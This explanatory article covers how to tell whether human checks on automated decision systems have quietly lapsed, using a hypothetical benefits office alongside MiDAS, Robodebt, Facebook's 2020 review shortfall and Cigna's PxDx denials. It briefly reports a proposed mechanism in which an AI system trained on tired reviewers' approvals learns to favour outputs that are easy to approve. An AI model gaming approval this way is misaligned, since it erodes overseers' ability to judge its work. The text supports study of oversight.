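# Detecting the Loss of Human Oversight in a Deployed AI System When No Record of the Removed Checks Survives

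## What a human check does and how it disappears

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an official or employee would otherwise make, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit, a payment looks like fraud or a photograph breaks a website's rules. The software may be a short list of fixed rules or a large machine-learning model. Organisations that adopt it often keep some people to review its decisions, and many laws restrict decisions made without human involvement. Later those people may leave, run short of time or hand the work to a second program. If nobody recorded the errors they caught, the organisation cannot easily tell whether its decisions have got worse.

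What these people do is usually called human oversight. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a briefing titled *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The briefing defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A check is a step in that work where a person can examine a decision and change it, stop it or escalate it to someone else.

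### A benefits office in numbers

In an imaginary benefits office, a program decides 100,000 claims a year and refuses entitled claimants in 4% of them. That 4% is the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong before anyone checks them. This example ignores payments to people who were not entitled to them. Reviewers see cases before the letters go out and correct 70% of the wrongful refusals, which is their catch rate. An override is a reviewer's reversal of the program's decision. An escape is a wrongful refusal that gets past the reviewers and takes effect.

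Escapes = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With the check in place, 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 1,200 wrongful refusals take effect each year. Without it, all 4,000 do, so 2,800 more people a year go without money they were due, even though the program runs exactly as it did before.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The 70% catch rate might mean that 80% of the wrongful refusals reach a reviewer, who recognises 87.5% of those. An office that sends fewer cases for review therefore lowers its catch rate, even if it keeps all its reviewers.

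A label is a trusted judgement of whether a particular decision was right. A baseline is a measurement taken before a change, for comparison with later ones. An audit trail records what was decided, who or what checked it, and the result. The benefits office has no baseline or audit trail, and nobody recorded the 4% error rate or the 70% catch rate. Nobody could work out those rates from a tally of overrides, even if one survived. An error rate of 4% and a catch rate of 70% would produce 2,800 overrides a year, but so would an error rate of 14% and a catch rate of 20%. In the second case, the check was missing 11,200 wrongful refusals a year while it was still running.

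### What a reviewer produces

The most visible product of a human check is a correction. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person may play in an automated process and divides the corrective role into three. A reviewer may correct a decision that is factually wrong, one that follows the rule but is wrong in the circumstances, or one that reproduces a bias society rejects. In the paper's example of the second kind, a program estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust the estimate.

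Some corrections are typical of benefits work. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find fraud between 2013 and 2015, and later had staff review the findings. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals through May 2017. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, so the person appeared to have worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something that was not in the file.

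Every case a reviewer examines also produces a label, even when the reviewer agrees with the program. Nobody can calculate an error rate without labels, but they are only as good as the judgement behind them. *Beyond accuracy* concedes that some of the human-coded labels in its experiment may be wrong. The standard for a correct finding can also change. The US Department of Labor disallowed Michigan's wage averaging only after the state agency had been using it, so an official who followed agency practice in 2014 could have marked as correct a finding that a colleague reversed in 2017. Developers also use labels in training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that when developers treat a tired reviewer's approvals as evidence of success, the system may come to favour outputs that are easy to approve. They have not measured this proposed mechanism,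 but it follows readily from how developers use such signals.

A correction helps one claimant, but when a reviewer keeps seeing the same mistake and tells the programmers or a colleague, that warning helps everyone whose claim comes later. This third product of the check may be no more than a remark in a corridor. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which aims to detect and remedy them. In those terms, an override is control over a single decision, while oversight of the whole system depends on labels and warnings.

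The last product of a human check is a working standard of what counts as wrong. No written rule settles every case, so the people applying it fill the gaps. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) takes this idea from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who studied how police officers, teachers and judges make policy in practice. Such officials can refine their understanding of a rule while deciding an unfamiliar case. An algorithm applies its existing boundary, which changes only afterwards, if someone supplies feedback. Facebook's moderators had to refine a rule in this way after 2008, when mothers protested at the removal of breastfeeding photographs and the company relaxed its ban on nudity. The moderators then had to decide whether a picture still counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not feeding, or if the child was older, or was an adult.

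Some direct evidence suggests that nobody can write such a standard out in full beforehand. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. The study was small, with nine people and one task, but Alkhatib and Bernstein describe the same pattern in public officials. This pattern implies that even a complete procedures manual will lack part of what the reviewers knew.

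### Three ways of losing a check

An organisation can abolish the check outright. MiDAS is the best-documented case in a benefits office. Crootof and colleagues recount that the system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never looked at, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer, with no official involved. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the outcome of the full re-examination, which covered 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed.

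| How the agency first reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Crootof and colleagues give an earlier figure of 93% for the program alone. The gap of 41 points may not be due to the investigators alone, because the agency did not assign cases to the two routes at random, and the cases it referred may have been different from the start. The percentages also cover only findings of fraud, so they are not error rates for all the agency's decisions. Still, the program working alone produced tens of thousands of wrong findings, and the route with an investigator let through nearly ten thousand. The agency learned this only by sending staff back through the files between 2016 and August 2017.

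Perhaps more often, the check survives in name only. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by matching tax and benefit data, employees who were formally responsible for validating the debt notices passed many of them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Robodebt also abolished a check in which compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before raising any debt.

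The law gives organisations one reason to keep a nominal reviewer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation attaches certain rights only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and *Humanwashing* (2026) describes how such rules reward an organisation for claiming a human in the loop without explaining what that human does. Nominal review also arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its configuration or the firm's policy states.

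From outside, a nominal check can be hard to tell from a real one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. The benefits office cannot apply this rule because it has no measured error rate. Frequent agreement alone does not show that a check is nominal. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is a fair reason for suspicion, but the reviewers in the benefits office, who are doing their job, leave 97.2% of the program's decisions standing.

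In the remaining case, software takes over the check. Facebook now uses algorithms to detect nudity, and Alkhatib and Bernstein observe that the trained system simply removes several kinds of photograph that its moderators once argued over. The review stage still appears on the organisation chart, and the audit trail may be fuller than before. The software keeps producing corrections and labels, but their quality is unknown until someone compares them with human judgement. Shankar and colleagues warn that language models used as evaluators inherit the problems of the models they evaluate. Nobody reconsiders the rule when an odd case comes up, unless the organisation arranges for that separately.

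### Why a reviewer on paper may not be a working check

Research gives little reason to assume that the missing reviewers were effective and that removing them therefore did harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen require that a human keep discretion, and seven require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green then compared these requirements with experiments and field studies and concluded that people cannot reliably meet them. People defer to automated advice (a tendency called automation bias), and when they override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently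 overrode recommendations to release defendants, and detention rates rose. Green reports one contrary result, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

The benefits-office example assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. If they reversed 3% of the 96,000 correct decisions, they would add 2,880 errors, more than the 2,800 they correct.

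The EDPS agrees with much of Green's criticism and warns that a nominal overseer creates a false sense of security that can let a flawed system run unexamined. It is more hopeful that oversight can be made to work. Following earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, it names four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. Green had already argued that officials in most high-stakes settings have the authority to override, and that it has not improved outcomes. He would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they may use the algorithm.

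Much of Green's field evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will offend again, where the reviewer cannot look up the answer. A benefits reviewer can telephone an employer, so catch rates are plausibly higher in that work, though the 44% in Michigan is a reason not to assume so. An office with no records has to treat its past catch rate as unknown, and it could have been close to zero.

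### Three separate questions

Someone who arrives at the benefits office after the event has to find out whether people are still checking, what their checking revealed while it worked, and whether the system is failing now.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The office may have dismissed every reviewer but bought a better program with an error rate of 1%, in which case 1,000 wrongful refusals take effect each year, fewer than the 1,200 that got past the old check. Or the reviewers may all still be at work and catching 70% of wrongful refusals, but a change in the kind of claims coming in has raised the program's error rate to 12%, so 3,600 get past them. Even if an investigator can show that the reviewers have gone and that the program is refusing entitled people today, they still need some idea of what the reviewers used to find to say how much of that harm is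 new.

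## Why the evidence of failure leaves with the reviewers

An investigator needs labels to find out whether the program in the benefits office is failing now. The reviewers produced them whenever they examined a file, so when the reviewers left, the office stopped correcting wrongful refusals and also lost its means of counting them. Even before then, the labels were an incomplete record of the program's errors, because they covered only the files that somebody had chosen to open.

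### Labels for only some of the cases

Suppose the program refuses 30,000 of the 100,000 claims it decides each year. As before, 4,000 refusals are wrongful, so the true error rate is 4%. The reviewers have time for 10,000 refusals and pick the ones that look doubtful. Their selection includes 3,200 of the wrongful refusals, and they recognise 2,800 of these. Applying the 28% they found wrongful to all 30,000 refusals would give an estimate of 8,400, or an error rate of 8.4%, while assuming that every unopened file was correct would give 2.8%.

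Researchers call this situation selective labels, because labels exist only for cases that someone chose to examine or to treat in a particular way. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that person. Testing a prediction program on released defendants therefore tests it only on people whom a judge already considered fairly safe. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the more general point that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve. In the benefits office, the new arrangement has also shut down that process.

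Medical statisticians have long dealt with a version of this problem, called verification bias. Doctors usually send a patient for a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only if a cheaper screening test looks abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an imaginary cancer-screening programme with 500 patients.

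| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Found to have the disease | Estimated to have it in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

A test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, corresponds to a check's catch rate. Among the biopsied patients, the scan flagged 50 of the 55 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied most of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others, so that calculation leaves out most of the people whom the scan missed. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983, which assumes that patients without a biopsy resemble biopsied patients with the same scan result. Under this assumption, two thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have the disease, as do one eighth of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117,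 or 57%, so the scan misses 43% of cases rather than 9%.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the five patients in the bottom row. If only two of the 40 biopsies there had found disease, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if none had, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers note that the count could easily have been two instead of five by chance. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study found no missed cases among the women it verified, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. An organisation that reviews mostly suspicious cases has the same problem, because it has the fewest labels for the errors its selection misses.

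### Assumptions that restore an estimate

The Begg and Greenes correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that, among cases that look alike on file, whether someone examined a case is unrelated to whether the decision was wrong. Statisticians then call the labels missing at random. The second is that someone examined at least some cases of every kind, which is called overlap or positivity.

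The missing-at-random assumption fails if a reviewer opens a file because the claimant called in distress and the call is not recorded. If people with good claims are more likely to call, the examined files will contain more errors than unexamined files with the same recorded details, and collecting more data of the same kind will not correct this bias.

Overlap is often the less plausible condition. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the cases experts find easiest may never receive a label. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no records show how such defendants behave on bail. The researchers suggest instead assuming that a decision is correct where experts almost always make the same one. They tried this on data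 from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. They counted a referral as needing no investigation if a model of the call workers' behaviour gave it less than a 5% chance of being investigated. This made no difference to measured performance on the real data, probably because few referrals fell below the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that experts can also agree because they share a mistake. Michigan's unemployment agency routinely averaged wages, and this method would have counted the resulting fraud findings as correct.

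Disagreement between decision-makers can also be useful. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases many people whom the strict one would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method they call contraction. They start with the people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record. They let a program detain the riskiest of them until its release rate matches the strict judge's, then compare the share of the remaining defendants who fail to appear with the share among those the strict judge released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges, and estimates that a program could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. A benefits office could use the same idea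 if it had assigned files to reviewers at random, some reviewers had examined many more than others, and it knew who had examined what.

### What remains without assumptions

An investigator who accepts none of these assumptions can still calculate limits on the error rate. In the benefits office, the reviewers found 2,800 wrongful refusals and left 20,000 unopened. If all the unopened refusals were correct, the total is 2,800, and if all of them were wrongful, it is 22,800. The error rate therefore lies between 2.8% and 22.8%, provided the reviewers' labels are right. That range is too wide for most purposes, though it rules out an error rate of 1%.

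Liu, Molinari and Velez (June 2026, revised October), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, confirm that without restrictions on how cases came to be labelled, any values for the missing labels fit the observed data. They study the trade-off between a program's accuracy and its equal treatment of two groups, which they can estimate from the labelled cases if labels are missing at random and overlap holds. Even with no assumption about why labels are missing, they can sometimes establish that a different program would be better without knowing how accurate the present one is.

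The method assumes that the present program is right in every unlabelled case, which is the assumption least favourable to any replacement. Suppose that a replacement would grant 1,500 of the claims that the present program refuses. Reviewers have labelled 1,000 of these and found the replacement right in 900 cases and the present program right in 100. The replacement therefore makes 800 fewer errors in the labelled cases, counting wrongful payments as well as wrongful refusals. Even if it were wrong about all 500 unlabelled claims, it would still make 300 fewer errors overall. Liu and colleagues give a procedure for finding the replacement with the largest guaranteed improvement. The replacement must make fewer errors for both groups and must not widen the gap between their rates of favourable decisions.

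An office could use this result to justify changing its program, but it would not learn how many people the current one wrongly refuses. The guarantee covers only yes-or-no outcomes, and Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data. They also exclude any kind of case that has no labels or whose labels are all the same.

### When no new labels arrive

That exclusion covers the whole benefits office once its reviewers have gone. None of this year's 30,000 refusals has a label, so anywhere from zero to 30,000 may be wrongful. The Begg and Greenes correction divides the number of errors found by the number of cases examined, and both are now zero. Contraction has no known outcomes to work with. Liu and colleagues' comparison cannot favour any replacement, because it would count every disagreement with the present program as the replacement's mistake.

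The office in this example has no old labels either, though they would help a little. An investigator could use them to measure the program's error rate on past claims, then apply that rate to current claims by assuming that neither the claims nor their correct answers had changed since. Either change is called drift, and an investigator needs new labels to tell whether it has altered the error rate.

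### Two explanations for 200 complaints

The office does still receive complaints. Their number depends on the program, the check and the people whom the office has wronged:

Complaints = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × share of victims who complain

The equation assumes that every complaint is justified. Suppose 200 arrive in a year, as we would expect if the check were gone. An office with a working check and a worse program could receive the same number.

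| | Check gone | Check working |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 6.67% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 70% |
| Wrongful refusals that take effect | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of victims who complain | 5% | 10% |
| Complaints | 200 | 200 |

The office without a check harms twice as many people. The most useful extra fact is the share of victims who complain, because dividing the number of complaints by that share gives the number of escapes: 200 ÷ 0.05 = 4,000, or 200 ÷ 0.10 = 2,000. That share is hard to learn from the complaints themselves, because complainants are another self-selected group. To measure it, someone has to find victims who kept quiet by examining refusals that nobody has complained about, for instance a random sample.

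The two offices also differ in their error rates and catch rates, so knowing either rate would also tell them apart. But an investigator in a real office has more than two possibilities to consider. Even if they prove that nobody is checking, so that the catch rate is zero, the 200 complaints fit an error rate of 4% with 5% of victims complaining, 1% with 20%, or 10% with 2%. The number of people harmed could be 1,000 or 10,000. If the investigator instead learns that 5% of victims complain, they know that 4,000 wrongful refusals took effect. They still cannot tell whether the program has an error rate of 4% and no check, or an error rate of 13.3% and a check that catches 70%. The number of complaints depends on the error rate, the catch rate and the share of victims who complain, so the investigator must learn two of these to work out the third.

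Comparing complaint counts from before and after the change would help only if the share of wrongly refused people who complain had stayed the same. With the old check in place, 1,200 wrongful refusals took effect each year, and if 10% of those people complained, the office received 120 complaints. Without the check, the same program would produce 4,000 wrongful refusals, and the same 10% would produce 400 complaints. But if the office closed its telephone line in the same reorganisation and the share fell to 3%, it would receive 120 complaints, the same number as before.

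### Evaluation blindness

A steady complaint count of this kind is one way a failure can be silent, with every automatic indicator still looking normal while it lasts. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, August 2026) formally defines the condition behind such failures. A measurement is blind to a class of failure if its reading while the system is failing is indistinguishable from that of a healthy system, and no other signal reveals the discrepancy. In the benefits office, the program could keep answering claims promptly and refusing its usual share of them while it refused the wrong people.

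Bajaj calls blindness structural when nothing computed from the available signals could distinguish the failing system from a healthy one, and incidental when some monitor would have detected the failure but nobody installed it. Installing the monitor fixes incidental blindness, but structural blindness requires a different kind of measurement, such as human judgement of the outputs.

The reversals in Michigan show the difference. The blindness to wage averaging was incidental, because anyone who knew it was a mistake could have searched the agency's own data for it. But no monitor that read only the files could have found the errors that staff discovered by reaching the claimant. While an office has reviewers who telephone people, their findings are among its available signals. Dismissing the reviewers can therefore make the office structurally blind to a failure it could previously detect.

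Bajaj also collected 36 public incidents and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent. None of the 19 triggered an alert, and they were discovered through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Bajaj drew the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company post-mortems and the technology press, selecting those with documented harm. The dataset also contains 14 composite incidents based on anonymised company experience, which Bajaj leaves out of the 53%.

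The collection is not a random sample of AI failures, and it is biased in both directions. It probably contains too few faults that set off an alarm and were over in an hour, because those seldom reach a court, and it cannot contain failures that nobody ever noticed. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation system itself, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second engineer independently classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but only one person judged which incidents were silent. The collection is described as one of failures in large language models, yet its sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999. Horizon produced false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people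 who ran local branches. It is still a good example of a silent failure, because the Post Office treated the system's own figures as true in its audits.

The 53% should therefore not be read as a general rate. It does show that automatic monitoring often misses serious failures, and that people then find them by looking at the output or being harmed by it.

### Facebook in spring 2020

Facebook suddenly lost much of its human review and published figures from before and after. In March 2020, the company sent its content reviewers home because of the COVID-19 pandemic and relied more heavily on software. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, wrote that the company acted on less suicide and self-injury content from April to June because it had fewer reviewers (Rosen, 2020). Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability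 to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that the number of items acted on fell between the first and second quarters of 2020 from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook, and from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram, which the company also owns.

These counts depend on both how much violating content there was and what share of it the company detected and acted on, so a lower count may mean that there was less to find or that the company missed more. Suppose Instagram had 1.625 million such items in each quarter. In the first quarter, it would have acted on 80% of them and missed 325,000. In the second, it would have acted on 17% and missed 1.35 million. The count would have fallen by 79% while harm rose, because the company missed more than four times as many items.

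The true volume of such content is unknown, but later figures support Rosen's explanation. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) shows the Instagram count back at 1.3 million for July to September. Most reviewers were working again by August, largely from home. Harm may not have risen in proportion to the loss of reviewers, because the company assigned those it had to the most dangerous material, such as live videos. Other factors also affected the counts. The figure for Facebook itself had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, although reviewers were at work for most of that time.

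Appeals also provided less evidence in the same months. The company could not always offer them, and Gizmodo reports that they fell to nearly zero in every category. People could still register disagreement, and Facebook restored some posts without an appeal, including 533,000 that it had removed as terrorist content. The lack of appeals did not show that the company's decisions were accurate, because it had largely stopped offering them. Appeals also come mostly from people whose posts have been removed, so they would have revealed little about harmful posts that the company had left up.

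Prevalence, the estimated percentage of views that are of violating content, is a better measure of what users are exposed to. Facebook could not calculate it that quarter for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity and sexual activity. Rosen said this was because the company had put removing harmful content ahead of measuring it. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) attributes both the missing prevalence figures and the curtailed appeals to the temporary reduction in review capacity. For suicide and self-injury content, the company published only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, so prevalence could have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without exceeding it.

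On a press call that August (transcript in Facebook, 2020), Rosen explained why the company could not rely on the software alone. Reviewers' decisions train the software to detect similar posts, and the company also needs people to measure how well it works and adjust it. When the company had too few reviewers, it had to choose between having them remove content and having them measure what remained.

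A rising count can also mislead. Facebook acted on 22.5 million items of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first. A French journalist on the call asked whether there had simply been more hate speech while people were confined to their homes. Rosen attributed the increase to wider use of automation, and said the company wanted to measure prevalence but did not yet have a figure. In November it published its first estimate, that hate speech accounted for 0.10% to 0.11% of views between July and September. There was no earlier figure to compare it with, so it could not show whether hate speech had increased in the spring.

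## Telling whether people are still checking

The benefits office could interpret its 200 complaints more easily if it knew whether anyone still reviewed the files. Even if it never logged its reviews, its database probably shows when each decision took effect, whose log-in released it, what the outcome was and what the letter to the claimant said. Human review leaves patterns in such data, but each pattern can have another cause, so an investigator should look for several that agree.

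| Evidence | With real review | Without it | Innocent cause of the same appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Varies widely and is longer for complicated files | A few seconds, whatever the file contains | Reviewers read the files elsewhere and submit their results together |
| Overrides | Concentrated in difficult or unusual cases | Few or none, even in difficult cases | The program has improved, or the claims have become easier |
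| Working hours | Output follows shifts, weekends and holidays | Output stays the same when staff are away | The database releases finished work overnight, or contractors cover absences |
| Differences between reviewers | Some people reverse more decisions than others | Every log-in has nearly the same rate | Thorough training or very clear rules |
| Written reasons | Mention facts particular to the case | Repeat the same sentences with a new name and date | Lawyers insist on standard wording |

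### Time per decision at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of Cigna, a large US health insurer. Over two months of 2022, its doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx checks each billed procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

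At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took 100 hours. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours. An investigator can do a similar calculation even where nobody timed the work. One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over the 41 weekdays in those months, eight-hour days would allow less than ten seconds per claim, even if the doctor did nothing else. The benefits office could work out the same limit for its own staff using only dates and log-ins.

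In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna accused ProPublica's story of factual errors and gross mischaracterisation. It describes PxDx as simple code-matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, with no algorithm or artificial intelligence. The company automatically pays 94% of claims that go through PxDx and says its medical directors review those whose codes do not match. Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, adds that these claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. Cigna's response offers no alternative to the figure of 1.2 seconds per claim, a rate at which a batch of 50 takes one minute.

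A minute might be long enough to glance at 50 pairs of codes, but it is far too short to read 50 patients' records, so the case depends on what the doctors were supposed to check. The EDPS says review time should suit the task, because confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed because, Courthouse News reports, Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a court filing from August, shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence and asking for more time.

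Appeals would have been a poor guide to all this. Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

### What a falling override rate means

If overrides in the benefits office fall from 2,800 a year to 700, the program may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention.

| | Better program | Inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 4% |
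| Wrongful refusals before review | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 17.5% |
| Overrides | 700 | 700 |
| Wrongful refusals that take effect | 300 | 3,300 |

The timing and distribution of overrides may distinguish these cases, though the total number cannot. If a software update caused the fall, overrides should drop for every reviewer soon after the update, mainly in the kinds of claim it affected. If a new productivity target caused it, time per file should fall too, and some reviewers will probably give in to the pressure sooner than others. If nobody has changed the program, its error rate can have fallen only because the claims are different, which the investigator can partly check by comparing their recorded details with those of earlier years.

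Reviewers may also notice errors but not correct them. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Overrides might then disappear even though reviewers spend as much time on each file as before.

### Working hours and individual reviewers

An investigator can check whether output falls when reviewers are on holiday. If half of them are away for a week and the office releases as many reviewed decisions as usual, either their colleagues have doubled their pace or the review was taking little of anyone's time. The hour at which decisions appear is weaker evidence. A steady flow at three in the morning may be automatic, but the database may also be releasing work that people finished in the afternoon, or the reviewers may be abroad. Cigna, for example, had nurses in the Philippines reviewing patient files.

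Comparing individual reviewers is more informative when the office assigns files at random. Suppose ten reviewers each receive 1,000 of the doubtful refusals and reverse 28% of them on average. If they all applied the same standard, chance would usually put each total between about 250 and 310. Totals ranging from 150 to 400 would suggest that different people are making different judgements. If all ten totals fell within the narrower range, the reviewers might be unusually consistent, or a single program might be making the decisions under all ten log-ins. Without random assignment the comparison fails, because someone who receives the hardest files will reverse more of them.

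The reviewer who is still checking may look like the least efficient one to an investigator who sees only how long each case took. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that the company tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each case. Debby Day, one of those doctors, said managers told her to work faster while she was finding files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the file, avoiding an almost certain denial.

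### Written reasons

A letter that explains a decision can show whether its author knew the case. ProPublica's story begins with Nick van Terheyden, a physician who became suspicious when Cigna sent him a vague letter denying his claim for a vitamin D test as not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the test had by then confirmed that he had one. An outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

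When an office writes its letters from templates, an investigator can remove the names and dates and count how many letters are identical. That count is less useful once a language model writes the letters, because it can word each one differently and include details from the file. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in scientific peer review, where experts write reports on papers submitted to a conference or journal. Several large conferences publish these reports, and many date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers can use the older reports as a baseline even though nobody collected them for that purpose.

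### Estimating AI-written text from word frequencies

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the text in conference reviews a language model had written or substantially changed. They took reviews written by people from 2018 to 2022, had a language model write reviews under the same instructions, and measured how often each adjective appeared in the two collections. Some adjectives were far more common in the model's reviews. In reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, a sentence was almost 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as in earlier years.

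The method treats a new set of reviews as a mixture of the two kinds of text. Let α be the unknown share from the language model. For a sentence x, P(x) is the probability that human writing would contain exactly its combination of adjectives, and Q(x) is the same probability for the model's writing. The researchers calculate each by multiplying together the probabilities that each adjective is present or absent. They then choose the α that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising

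log L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

An invented example with a single word shows why this works better for a population than for one review. Suppose the word appears in 1 in 1,000 human sentences and 10 in 1,000 AI sentences. In 100,000 sentences written entirely by people, we would expect to find it in 100. If it appears in 190, the best estimate is that AI wrote 10% of the sentences, because 90 of the 90,000 human sentences and 100 of the 10,000 AI sentences would contain it. But a sentence with the word has only a 53% chance of being AI-written (100 out of 190), and 9,900 of the 10,000 AI sentences don't contain it, so a single sentence can't show who wrote it. Counting many adjectives instead of one word makes the estimate more precise, but a single review still has too few sentences for a reliable verdict.

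Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share of AI text, while the best detector that classifies text piece by piece was off by as much as 11.2 points. In real reviews, the estimated share ranged from 6.5% of sentences at a robotics conference to 16.9% at a language processing conference. The team found no significant increase at 15 Nature group journals.

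The estimated share of AI-written text was higher in reviews that showed other signs of reduced attention, such as being submitted within three days of the deadline, closely resembling the other reviews of the same paper, or coming from reviewers who did not reply to the authors' responses. It was also higher among reviewers who reported low confidence. These are correlations, and an overworked reviewer might have written a late and generic report without using AI.

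α could be high even if people made all the judgements, because reviewers may have read the papers, made notes and had a language model turn the notes into prose. Liang and colleagues simulated this by reducing old reviews to outlines and having a model expand them, and their method counted the expanded reviews as AI text. Correcting only spelling and grammar barely changed α.

The benefits office could try the same comparison if claimants' files still contain letters from the years when people wrote the reasons. It would need enough letters to measure word frequencies, and a language model similar to the one it suspects of writing the reasons now. A change in the kind of claims or in the staff could also alter the vocabulary.

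### Counts for 2025 and 2026

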